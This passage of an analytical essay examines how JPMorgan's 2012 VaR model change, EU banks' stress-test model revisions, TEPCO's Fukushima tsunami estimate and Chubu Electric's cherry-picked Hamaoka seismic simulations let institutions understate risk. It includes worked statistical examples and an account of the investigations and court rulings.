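The traders also changed how they valued their positions. Dealers quote one price for buying a derivative and another for selling it, and a holder may have some freedom to choose a value between the two. As losses grew, the traders moved their values from near the middle of that range to near the favourable edge. They could defend each value as lying within the range, but in a recorded call in March, one trader told another that he couldn't keep this going. The bank later concluded that the traders had understated their losses, and in July it added $660 million to the first-quarter losses. Choosing a value within the range is permitted, but it becomes falsification when the traders present that value as an honest estimate in order to hide a loss.

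### Whether JPMorgan meant to mislead

There is a fairly strong case that the model change was innocent. Work on the new model began in 2011, before the breach. CIO staff thought the old model exaggerated the risk, and someone praised the new one in an email for explaining changes in VaR much better. New capital rules were also about to require better models. Someone who sincerely believed all this would be impatient with the reviewers and glad to see the limit problem disappear. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase blamed poor judgement and a failure to increase scrutiny as the portfolio became more complex.

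Other emails suggest that the staff were less detached. In January the CIO calculated the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $20.9 billion, although the bank's quantitative research group had put the December average at $40.3 billion. In March an employee wrote that the CIO could not defend its positions if it had to reduce them, and needed to "win on the methodology". The emails in the Senate subcommittee's exhibits show that staff hurried the VaR model because it would end the breach, but not that anyone knew it was wrong, or had tried several models and kept the one with the lowest result. This record fits deliberate timing and motivated judgement about the model's quality better than a search for the lowest figure.

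The VaR limit was the bank's own, so exceeding it broke no regulation. But supervisors and investors also relied on VaR. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main supervisor, had received reports of the breaches. One of its officials agreed at the Senate hearing that the new measure should have been a red flag, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013). JPMorgan later told the securities regulator that it had not been obliged to disclose the change before May. It had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report, so it argued that there was no model change to disclose, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. By that argument, a bank could use a convenient model for a whole quarter without disclosing it, as long as it switched back before filing its report.

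### The European stress tests of 2014 and 2016

One bank's emails cannot show how common such changes are, but the European Banking Authority (EBA) runs stress tests that allow a comparison across many banks. It publishes an adverse scenario, such as a deep recession, and each bank projects its losses over the next three years under the required assumption that its balance sheet stays the same. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, explain that supervisors then examine the projections and compare them with their own results. A bank knows the scenario before it submits its projections, so it can see what its existing model implies and decide whether to revise it.

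Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, asked how much of the change in projected loan losses between the 2014 and 2016 tests came from revised models. Let $L_{14}$ and $L_{16}$ be the losses that a bank projected in the two tests, and let $\hat L$ be the loss that its 2014 model would have given in 2016, with the new scenario and the new loans. Then

$$L_{16}-L_{14}=(\hat L-L_{14})+(L_{16}-\hat L)$$

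The first bracket is the effect of the new scenario and loans with the model held constant, and the second is the effect of changing the model. Suppose a bank projected losses of 3% of its loans in 2014 and 3.2% in 2016, but its old model would have given 4.5% for 2016. Its projected losses rose by only 0.2 points because the new model offset 1.3 of the 1.5 points that the harsher test would have added.

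Banks do not publish their models, so Niepmann and Stebunovs had to estimate $\hat L$ from the detailed test results, allowing for changes in the riskiness of the loans. Model changes reduced losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most because of the new scenario. The changes were greater at banks that relied more on internal ratings, and so had more models of their own to adjust. The changes also helped explain why market reactions differed across banks when the EBA published the 2016 results.

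An estimation error could create part of this pattern. If the estimate of $\hat L$ is too high for some bank, the scenario effect looks too large and the model change looks like a reduction of the same size. Let the true scenario effects vary across banks with variance $\sigma_a^2$, let the errors in $\hat L$ have variance $\sigma_e^2$, and suppose that the true model changes have nothing to do with either. A regression of measured model changes on measured scenario effects then has the slope

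$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If errors in a researcher's estimate make up a fifth of the measured variance, banks will seem to offset 20 cents of every extra euro of losses when they have offset nothing. The market reaction is a useful check because such errors give investors no reason to buy or sell a bank's shares. The errors would tend to hide a link between model changes and share prices.

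Real model changes need not be dishonest either. Banks learn from each test, and supervisors may persuade those with unusual models to move closer to the rest. One draft of Niepmann and Stebunovs' paper calls the changes "realistic", but the abstract published in July 2018 omits that word from the same sentence. Sincere modellers might also use the previous result as a guide, looking for a mistake if a new projection is far above it and submitting the projection if it is close. This would smooth losses from one test to the next, which is what Niepmann and Stebunovs found. Kok's *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away* (2018) describes the suspected behaviour more harshly, as systematic model changes that minimise losses under the adverse scenario. A bank that only wanted low losses would also cut them when the new scenario was mild, so smoothing alone fits the sincere explanation slightly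 better.

There was room for either kind of behaviour. Grundke, Pliszka and Tuchscherer tested several versions of a common type of stress-test model on American data from 2004 to 2016 and found that small modifications could change the results greatly, as Central Banking reported in *Stress tests vulnerable to ‘model risk’*.

The EBA has since taken some calculations away from the banks. In 2023 it began supplying fee income projections from supervisors' models, according to Grant Thornton's *EBA release 2023 stress test*. For 2025 the European Central Bank took over most forecasting of margins and reference rates for interest income, as PwC explains in *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025*. Both changes concern income, while Niepmann and Stebunovs studied loan losses. There seems to be no similar study of model changes in the 2023 or 2025 tests, so it is unclear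 whether banks still smooth their losses this way.

### Why approving each model misses the timing

A reviewer normally checks whether a new model uses a sound method, suitable data and correct code. These checks are useful, but they don't reveal why the bank is replacing its model now. A simple calculation shows how much that reason can matter.

Suppose a portfolio's true VaR and its limit are both $100 million, and sound models give unbiased estimates with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $20 million. The bank keeps its first model if the estimate is below the limit. Otherwise it builds a second model independently and accepts its estimate. Half the time the bank keeps the first model, and those estimates average about $84 million. The other half of the time it uses the second model, whose estimates average $100 million. The bank therefore reports about $92 million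 on average. If it may replace its model up to three times, the average falls to about $86 million.

All the new models are unbiased when they reach the reviewer. The bias comes from the old models that the bank keeps, because it never reopens a model whose answer is convenient. Correlation reduces this bias, as it does when picking the lowest of several estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, a single permitted replacement lowers the average by $4 million, compared with $8 million at zero correlation.

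Changing a model can also change how much risk an existing limit allows. JPMorgan had set its $125 million limit under the old model. Halving the reported VaR without changing the limit let the CIO take about twice as much risk as before. Even if the bank had believed the new model was more accurate, it could have asked what limit under that model matched the risk it had meant to allow.

### Running the old and new models side by side

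A rule could require a bank to run the old and new models on the same positions for some months before and after a change, and to report both results. The old model would determine whether the bank was within its limits until that period ended.

JPMorgan's email about 26 January gave figures from both the old and new models, but a longer comparison would have shown whether the new model was also lower before the breach, when there was no need for a lower figure. If it had stayed near half the old figure day after day, a reviewer would have had good reason to look for a missing factor of two. If the bank had kept running the old model after the change, it would have continued to show the breach while the traders were still buying. The correction in May suggests how large the figures would have been, since it put the CIO's average VaR under the old model at $129 million, more than the original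 limit for the entire bank.

In the stress tests, each bank would submit its 2016 losses from both its 2014 model and its new one. Supervisors would then know $\hat L$ directly, without the estimation error described above. They could see which banks had used a new model to cancel the effect of a harsher scenario, and ask those banks to explain the difference.

Overlapping results would also preserve a continuous record. JPMorgan used at least four VaR models for the derivatives between January 2012 and April 2013, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. Without overlaps, an outsider can't tell whether a change in VaR from one quarter to the next comes from the portfolio or the model.

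Running two models in parallel costs money, and an old one may be unable to handle a new kind of contract. The comparison also doesn't show which model is right. JPMorgan's old model might have exaggerated the risk, as its critics in the CIO believed, and a large gap between the models would then have been a reason to approve the new one. A parallel run also can't detect when a bank keeps its old model because it knows a better one would raise its reported risk. Supervisors could look for this by recording the direction of every model change over several years, since improvements made in good faith should sometimes raise the estimate.

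## Fukushima: the earthquake left out of the tsunami estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) also kept an old estimate for its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant when a new one showed more risk. A 2008 calculation put the highest tsunami the plant might face at nearly three times the old figure because it included one possible earthquake that the old estimate had left out. Almost three years later, TEPCO was still relying on the old method.

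Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and their emergency generators and switchboards were mostly on ground floors and in basements. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 cut off the outside electricity supply. The resulting tsunami flooded the site and disabled the emergency power, and three reactors melted down because TEPCO could no longer cool their fuel.

### How the 2002 method chose its earthquakes

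TEPCO first designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the wave that an earthquake in Chile had sent across the Pacific in 1960, according to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*. In February 2002 a committee of engineers and scientists published a standard procedure, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). For earthquakes where two of the Earth's plates meet, it has four main steps:

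1. Divide the sea into source regions and find the largest earthquake on record in each.
2. Describe that earthquake as a rectangle of rock that slips, and choose its size, depth and slip so that a simulation reproduces the tsunami heights on record.
3. Vary the rectangle's position, depth and angles within reasonable limits, and simulate the wave at the plant each time.
4. Take the highest wave and add the average high tide.

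The resulting heights were on average twice those of historical tsunamis, so the method was conservative for the earthquakes it included, but less so about where earthquakes could happen. The committee assumed that each source region had already had its largest earthquake, and it let modellers confine a source to the part of the region where such earthquakes were on record.

This mattered along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. The trench produces tsunami earthquakes, in which the fault slips slowly, causing little shaking but a large tsunami. The committee placed one such source in the north, off Sanriku, based on an 1896 earthquake, and another in the south, off Boso, based on a 1677 earthquake. It placed none along the trench between them, off Fukushima. It did include a source nearer the Fukushima coast, based on a 1938 earthquake, but its magnitude was only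 7.9.

TEPCO used this method to estimate a tsunami height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres. It raised some pumps and made some buildings more watertight. The ground under the reactors was more than four metres above the highest estimated wave.

### Who wrote the method

The committee included leading tsunami scientists as well as employees of TEPCO and other power companies. Its membership list does not show employers, but it includes Toshiaki Sakai and Makoto Takao, who later ran TEPCO's tsunami work. The utilities therefore helped write the standard they would use to assess their own plants.

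Membership shows that they had influence, but it doesn't show that they used it to keep Fukushima's estimate low. Justice Mamoru Miura, who examined the committee's work in a dissenting opinion published in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), thought that it had concentrated on the simulation technique and did not seem to have treated the division into source regions as a major issue. Sakai and Takao also pressed TEPCO in 2008 to accept a much higher figure, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to keep it low. Motivated judgement is still possible, because an engineer could have seen without a simulation that a large source directly in front of the plant would raise the estimate. But the evidence for honest error is stronger for the method than for what TEPCO did later.

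The method quickly became accepted practice. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers reports that the Japan Electric Association used it in its 2008 design guidelines, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cited those guidelines.

### The government's assessment of July 2002

Five months after the method appeared, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of the same waters. Its experts treated the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso as one region, because the Pacific plate sinks at a similar angle and depth along all of it. They counted three tsunami earthquakes there in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and concluded that the next could occur anywhere in the region. They put the chance of another within 30 years at about 20%.

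That percentage is easy to reproduce. Three earthquakes in 400 years is one every 133 years, and if they occur at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

$$1-e^{-30/133}=20\%$$

The experts assumed a fault about 200 kilometres long in a region of roughly 800 kilometres. Any stretch of that length, such as the one off Fukushima, would then have an earthquake about once in 530 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none there in 400 years is $e^{-400/530}$, or 47%. The lack of a recorded tsunami earthquake off Fukushima is therefore weak evidence that one could not happen. Comparing the 2002 method's results with past tsunamis could not reveal the problem, because its sources were placed to match those same tsunamis.

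The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked TEPCO about the assessment in August 2002. TEPCO replied that no tsunami earthquake had occurred off Fukushima in recorded history and that such earthquakes happened only in particular places. The agency told TEPCO to find out the basis for the government experts' view. TEPCO asked one of the experts, who said the group had adopted the conclusion despite his or her objection. TEPCO then told the agency that it would not include a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima in its design calculation and would address the possibility through probability studies, and the agency accepted this.

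### One source and 10 metres

In 2006 the government tightened its guidelines, and the agency told utilities to recheck their plants, including against tsunamis that were extremely rare but reasonable to expect. Around the end of 2007, TEPCO's tsunami engineers decided to adopt the long-term assessment. A TEPCO subsidiary took the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the trench off Fukushima, and varied its details as the 2002 method prescribed. In spring 2008 it reported that such an earthquake could produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres.

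This was close to a controlled experiment, because the subsidiary used the same procedure as before and the main change was the added source. The method's design height $D$ can be written as

$$D=\max_{s\in S}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta_s}h(s,\theta)$$

Here $S$ is the set of included sources, $\Theta_s$ is the range of positions, depths and angles the modeller tries for source $s$, and $h(s,\theta)$ is the simulated height at the plant. For TEPCO, $D$ was at most 5.7 metres. Suppose a source outside $S$ would send a wave of height $h_x$ to the plant. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $h_x$, so $D$ is the same whether the missing wave is 6 metres high or 60 metres high.

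A safety margin multiplies $D$ by some factor $m$, which protects the plant from the missing source only if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{h_x}{D}=\frac{15.7}{5.7}=2.75$$

The 5.7-metre estimate already reflected the method's usual caution about the included sources. Doubling it for extra safety would have given 11.4 metres, still 4.3 metres too low. A factor of 2.75 would have been enough, but nobody could have known to choose it without simulating the missing earthquake, which would have meant putting it back into the model. When TEPCO updated its seabed and tide data in 2009, the top of its range rose by 0.4 metres, whereas adding the missing earthquake raised the estimate by 10 metres.

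TEPCO left out tsunamis when it published the risk of a major radiation release. According to Okuyama's chapter *TEPCO and its governance*, which draws on trial records, TEPCO in 2002 and 2004 put the chance of damage to the containment vessels of reactors 1 to 4 at 1.0 to 1.5 in 100 million per year. That calculation covered only faults inside the plant, such as a loss of coolant. By the end of 2010, TEPCO's engineers may have known that a tsunami higher than the 10-metre site could be expected slightly less than once in 10,000 years. They also had reason to expect that such a flood would almost certainly damage the reactors. The published figure was therefore too low by a factor of several thousand, even if every number used to calculate it was right.

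### The estimates and the wave that came

| Date | Basis | Highest water level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | The civil engineers' method | 5.4–5.7 m |
| 2008 | The same method with the 1896 earthquake moved off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The civil engineers' method with new seabed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami, near the main buildings | about 15.5 m |

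The last figure is the 10-metre ground level plus the greatest flood depth near the main buildings, 5.5 metres. It is almost identical to the 2008 result, but the two floods were very different. In the 2008 simulation, the wave passed 10 metres only at the southeast of the site and stayed below that level to the east, in front of the reactors. The simulated water near reactor 4 was about 2.6 metres deep. In 2011 the sea also came over the east side and flooded almost the entire site.

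The earthquake was also far larger than anyone had assumed. The government's experts had identified the source missing from the tsunami estimate, but they expected a magnitude of about 8.2 on a scale based on the size of the tsunami. The actual figure was 9.1, which corresponds to more than 20 times the energy. TEPCO's calculation was a good reason to act, but it didn't predict what happened.

### Sending the question back to the engineers

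TEPCO's tsunami group began planning a breakwater and a seawall. At a meeting on 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the long-term assessment. TEPCO would keep its existing tsunami estimate until the society had finished. Takao later testified that he "lost heart" at the meeting, and Sakai regarded the decision as "buying time". Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, told prosecutors he had thought it unrealistic to defend the plant against a 15.7-metre tsunami. He admitted that the managers had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

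Because TEPCO had referred the question of the tsunami's height to the society, the height was still undetermined, and this held up other work. In 2009 the tsunami group proposed a team from several departments to plan protective measures. The manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment asked Sakai whether he could really expect busy manufacturers to work on a tsunami of undetermined height.

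TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre result only in March 2011, days before the earthquake. On 3 March its engineers also met officials who were preparing a new edition of the long-term assessment. The draft included a warning that huge tsunamis had struck the coast from Miyagi to central Fukushima several times. According to Okuyama, TEPCO asked for different wording because readers might think that earthquakes like the great one of 869 had happened repeatedly. By 8 March the officials had added a sentence saying there was not enough data to tell whether they had. TEPCO maintains that it only asked for an accurate description. The sentence may well have been accurate, but a company with a stake in the result had asked for it in a private meeting.

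### Unsettled science or an excuse for delay

TEPCO has maintained in court that its precautions were appropriate given the scientific knowledge of the time, and considerable evidence supports this. In 2003 the government's own experts graded the reliability of their assessment of these earthquakes as C, or slightly low. Researchers disagreed about whether the 1611 and 1677 earthquakes belonged in the same category, and some thought that the northern and southern parts of the trench behaved differently. In 2006 a government disaster-planning committee excluded earthquakes off Fukushima from its own work because none had occurred there repeatedly. TEPCO was following an accepted method, and the regulator had known since 2002 that the company would not include the source. The 869 earthquake was also uncertain. TEPCO surveyed the coast for sand left by its tsunami and found none in the south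 of Fukushima Prefecture.

Most of these doubts have innocent explanations. Miura points out that the C grade reflected a shortage of data, which is normal for rare earthquakes, and that the disaster-planning committee's decision was partly a policy choice about which areas should have to make plans. Neither the grade nor the decision showed that an earthquake off Fukushima was impossible, but the design calculation treated it as impossible because the 2002 method either includes an earthquake source or excludes it entirely.

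A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a manager gave the government's assessment only a one-in-five chance of being right, and thought that only a quarter of such earthquakes would flood the site. The yearly chance of a flood from this source would be

$$\frac{1}{530}\times\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{1}{10{,}600}$$

The IAEA's objective for existing reactors was that severe core damage from all causes combined should occur no more than about once in 10,000 years. Even a sceptic would have found that this one source accounted for nearly all of that allowed risk. TEPCO's engineers had similar numbers from surveying experts and weighting their conflicting opinions, which gave the disputed source a low probability rather than zero. TEPCO replies that methods for assessing plant safety against tsunamis in this way were still under development.

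Uncertainty was a good reason to ask for more research, but a much weaker one for assuming the lower figure and doing nothing else in the meantime. Okuyama describes cheaper precautions TEPCO could have taken without knowing the tsunami's exact height, such as watertight doors, protected rooms for important equipment and portable power supplies on higher ground. Another operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, fitted tsunami protection to buildings at its Tokai No. 2 plant between December 2008 and September 2009 for 33 million yen, a small sum for a power company.

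The 2002 estimate and the 2008 decision deserve different judgements. TEPCO made the 2002 estimate with a newly published method, and there is little sign that it searched for a low result. In 2008 it already had the high result when it decided to keep the low one. This suggests a deliberate choice, though managers who found 15.7 metres absurd may have sincerely believed that the society would agree with them. Leaving out the earthquake source was permitted, since the regulator had accepted it. TEPCO's failure to report the new result for almost three years is harder to defend, but it was an omission, not a false statement. TEPCO never submitted the final report of its recheck, which was due to assess tsunamis.

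### What the investigations found

According to Okuyama's summary, the main official inquiries blamed TEPCO's management as well as the tsunami. In 2012 a Japanese parliamentary commission criticised distorted risk management and a culture of manipulating the regulators, and a government committee found weaknesses in the company's attitude to safety. In 2014 the Atomic Energy Society of Japan said that TEPCO could not complain if people accused it of postponing necessary precautions. TEPCO had first insisted that its staff could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami, but in 2013 it conceded that waterproof battery rooms or backup power might have prevented the worst of the accident. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers also acknowledged that its members had failed to estimate the scale of the earthquake and tsunami.

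None of these inquiries described in detail how managers rejected the tsunami group's proposals. Prosecutors had gathered the evidence by 2013, but the public learned of it only when the engineers testified in a criminal trial that began in 2017 and the records reached the civil courts. As with JPMorgan's emails, outsiders could judge managers' motives only after investigators obtained the company's internal records.

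### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the long-term assessment obliged TEPCO to act. In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives in 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen such a large earthquake and tsunami (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*). The Tokyo High Court agreed (The Standard, *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*). In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro (The Japan Times, 2025). The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

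Shareholders sued former executives on TEPCO's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The court found that the government's assessment had considerable scientific reliability, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but the court did not consider it "pressing data" that required immediate precautions. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

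Evacuees have had more success in court against TEPCO than against the state. In March 2022 the Supreme Court left the company liable to them (Insurance Journal, 2022). Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable for accidents even when they are not at fault, so this outcome is weak evidence about the tsunami estimate. In June 2022 the same court ruled by three to one that the state did not have to pay. Most of the high courts that heard such claims had ruled that it did, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum.

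The Supreme Court of Japan's June 2022 ruling depended on whether government action would have prevented the accident. The court called the 15.7-metre calculation reasonable, but thought that TEPCO would have responded by building a seawall mainly to block water from the southeast, and that the real tsunami would probably have flooded the site anyway. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno voted with the majority but found it hard not to feel that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to examine the assessment.

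The majority also reasoned that experts before 2011 did not generally think a plant needed more than a seawall. Miura replied that TEPCO had not published its calculation, so experts had no chance to discuss what a plant facing such a wave would need. He concluded that watertight doors and similar measures would probably have prevented the accident, even though the wave was larger than TEPCO had calculated.

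## Hamaoka: choosing the representative earthquake

Chubu Electric Power owns the Hamaoka nuclear plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo. Unlike TEPCO, which left an earthquake out of its model, Chubu included the earthquakes its regulator asked for and then chose among its simulations of each one. The simulations were genuine, but the company misrepresented how it chose among them.

The Hamaoka nuclear plant is in an area where scientists expect a very large Nankai Trough earthquake, and its reactors have been idle since the government asked for a shutdown in 2011. To restart reactors 3 and 4, Chubu Electric had to convince the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan set up after the Fukushima accident, that it had properly estimated the standard ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must be able to withstand.

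### The procedure Chubu Electric described

Every pipe, pump and wall has a natural period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once, and responds most strongly to shaking at that period. Engineers therefore describe a ground motion by its response spectrum, which gives the peak response of simple structures with different natural periods.

*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026) describes two common ways to estimate the motion. The first uses a formula fitted to records of past earthquakes and needs only the new earthquake's size and distance. Chubu Electric used it to obtain a design spectrum for reactors 1 to 4 with a peak horizontal acceleration of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. The second simulates the rupture of the fault.

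Chubu Electric Power's simulations built a large earthquake by adding up many small ones spread over the fault. Random numbers set details that nobody can know in advance, such as the exact point in each patch of the fault where the waves start. Two runs for the same fault therefore gave different waves, and the company needed one "representative wave" for each case. The company's slides for Shizuoka Prefecture list 225 cases, each with its own assumptions about the earthquake, and 63 of them account for the strong amplification of shaking near reactor 5.

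On 18 January 2019 the company told the NRA how it chose the representative wave. It repeated the description in Chubu Electric's *Report on Inappropriateness in the Formulation of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026), which it submitted on 31 March 2026:

1. Run 20 simulations with different random numbers.
2. Calculate the response spectrum of each in three directions: north–south, east–west and vertical.
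3. Average the 20 spectra in each direction.
4. Take the simulation whose spectra differ least from the averages, adding up the differences in the three directions.

In symbols, the representative wave is number

$$i^*=\arg\min_{1\le i\le 20}\ \sum_{c}\ \lVert S_{i,c}-\bar S_c\rVert, \qquad \bar S_c=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}S_{i,c}$$

Here $S_{i,c}$ is the spectrum of simulation $i$ in direction $c$, and the double bars denote the gap between two spectra over all periods. If the 20 simulations are a random sample, the chosen wave will usually be close to the average of all the waves the fault model could produce. Kamisawa considers even this method too crude for a nuclear plant. About half the simulated versions of the same earthquake would shake the plant harder than the average one.

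### What its staff did instead

Chubu Electric's report describes two other procedures, method 1 and method 2. In method 1, staff had a contractor produce many sets of 20 waves. Combining ten random starting values for the rupture with ten for the small earthquakes would give 100 sets. Each set's representative wave was correctly chosen as the one closest to that set's average, but staff then picked the set whose representative wave they wanted. They began using this method in 2012 or earlier.

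Method 2 began in 2018, after the NRA made the assumptions harsher. At a meeting that May, the NRA told Chubu Electric to assess an earthquake on the A-17 fault, which lies close to the site and would rupture towards it. The NRA also objected that the company had placed the top of the earthquake-producing layer too deep, at 8 kilometres, so the company moved it to 5. A shallower source generally means stronger shaking. The staff found no suitable wave among the representatives of their 100 or so sets.

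They then put all the simulations, perhaps 2,000, into an Excel spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within the 1,200-gal design spectrum. They plotted these, picked one, and searched the whole pool for 19 others that would make it the closest of the 20 to their average.

For earthquakes in which the Nankai plate boundary and a nearby fault slip together, the staff expected such strong shaking that they did not try method 1 first. They kept only waves that fell below a ceiling, such as 1.1 times the design spectrum, and chose one from a handful of plots. Before adopting it, they checked it with the engineers responsible for making the equipment and buildings earthquake-resistant, which gave those engineers a say in how strong the earthquake would be.

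The pools could be larger than 2,000. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRA found the company had its contractor select favourable waves from more than 1,000 simulations, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

Kamisawa guesses that the aim was to avoid greatly exceeding 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 gal vertically. The spreadsheet step supports this guess, since the staff used the design spectrum as the filter. It also means that the 1,200-gal figure came from the formula rather than the rigged simulations. Simulations could have shown that the plant needed to withstand more, but it is unclear whether honest ones would have. In March 2026 Chubu Electric said it had not established what difference the two methods made to the results.

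### A set of 20 built around a weak wave

Suppose that a single number, the peak acceleration in gal, describes each simulation. The fault model produces values with a true average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 150, in a normal distribution. The company has a pool of 2,000 simulations and would like the representative wave to be 800 gal. It chooses these 20:

575, 610, 640, 655, 680, 705, 730, 755, 775, **800**, 825, 840, 850, 870, 895, 920, 945, 960, 985, 1,005

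Their average is 801 gal. The chosen wave, at 800 gal, is the closest to that average, and the next closest is 825 gal. The chosen wave therefore passes the test the company described to the regulator, even though it is 200 gal below the true average.

The company has not invented any of these values. A pool of 2,000 simulations should contain about 180 below 800 gal, 45 below 700 and nine below 610, so low ones are easy to find. The set's standard deviation of 130 gal also looks natural, since a random sample of 20 would vary that little or less nearly a quarter of the time.

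If the company took the 20 weakest simulations in the pool, their average would be about 600 gal, but the choice would be easier to notice because their standard deviation would be under 50. A larger pool would let the company avoid this problem. Only about one simulation in 2,000 would fall below 500 gal, but a pool of 30,000 should contain about 13 of them, enough to build an ordinary-looking set around a much weaker wave.

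Method 1 leaves less room to lower the result in this example, because each candidate has to be the genuine representative of a random set. These representatives vary around 1,000 gal with a standard deviation of only about 36, so the lowest of 100 would be around 910 gal. This is the selection effect described earlier for picking the lowest of several estimates, but averaging within each set has already removed most of the spread.

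Real waves give the company more room to choose a weak representative than this, because it compares them at many periods at once. The wave closest to the average overall may be well below it at the one period that matters for a particular pump. If there were very many periods and they were unrelated, the closest wave would hardly be closer to the average than any other at a given period, and the lowest of 100 representatives at that period could approach 620 gal. Values at neighbouring periods in a real spectrum tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would lie somewhere in between. It is harder to find a wave that is weak at every period, which may be why method 1 stopped working for A-17.

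### From the first objections to the withdrawal

Colleagues noticed the problem long before the regulator did. In August 2018 someone in the nuclear civil engineering department objected that the documents for the NRA did not say how the company selected representative waves. Others later questioned method 2 and repeatedly said that the documents should describe what the staff were doing, but nobody changed the documents. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021.

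The NRA meanwhile continued its review, and on 29 September 2023 it judged the standard ground motion to be broadly appropriate, according to the minutes of a meeting held by Shizuoka Prefecture (2024). Over the nine years of review, the regulator had pressed the company hard on which faults to include and how deep they were. The NRA's experts could use geology to challenge these inputs to the simulations, but they had no similar way to see which outputs the company had discarded.

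In February 2025 the NRA received a tip from outside the company. It contacted Chubu Electric in May. After the first meeting, company staff told the president that they could explain everything on technical grounds. Three more meetings followed, and on 30 October the NRA asked to see the originals of the contractor's reports, along with contracts showing what the company had told the contractor to do. Within four weeks the civil engineering department admitted to the company's compliance office that the reports revealed method 1 and that it had no reasonable explanation to give the NRA. It reported method 2 a few days later. Chubu Electric told the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

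The NRA found that after its hearings began in May 2025, some company staff went back to collect and rewrite data connected with the selection, affecting 69 of the 225 cases. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said in July 2026 that he suspected a cover-up. According to a column by Kanten (2026) on the website coki, the investigation also turned up an internal email whose writer worried about tips to outsiders.

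In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers reported improper conduct, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Chubu Electric published the report on 14 September and said it would withdraw both restart applications. Its president and chairman resigned, although the committee had not linked them directly to the manipulation. The company intends to apply again after reforming itself, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

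On 1 December, Xinhua's *Earthquake data fraud at Japanese nuclear plant rated "most serious"* (2026) relayed Japanese media reports that the NRA's secretariat had given the case the highest of four severity grades. The reports cited unnamed sources and said a penalty was likely before the end of the year.

### Why the March and September counts differ

Chubu Electric's report of March 2026 appears to describe a much smaller problem than the committee's. It says that staff used method 1 in at least 105 cases and method 2 in at least three. The company's accompanying *Outline of the Report* (2026) accounts for all 225:

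| Method, according to the contractor's reports | Chosen directly | Derived from another case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 105 | 35 | 140 |
| Method 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unclear | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| All cases | 185 | 40 | 225 |

When the company created a derived case by changing one assumption, such as how much stress the fault releases, it reused the random numbers from the basic case. Any difference between the two waves then came from the assumption and not from chance. This is good practice, but if the staff had picked the basic wave because it was weak, the derived wave would tend to be weak too.

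The March figures therefore already linked 145 cases to one of the two methods. The committee found impropriety in 208 cases and could not decide the other 17 because records were missing. The simplest explanation is that the committee confirmed all 145 and found enough evidence for 63 of the 80 unclear cases. But the two counts may not match case by case, because the company sorted cases by method while the committee looked for any improper conduct, including concealment.

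Employees also said in interviews that they used method 2 in 80 cases. This equals the three cases that the contractor's reports confirmed plus the 77 that staff chose directly by an unclear method. Chubu Electric does not say that these are the same cases, but if they are, staff used method 2 in many more than the three confirmed cases. The contractor's reports leave out the simulations that staff rejected, so they are poor evidence of the selection method.

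### Where permitted choice ended

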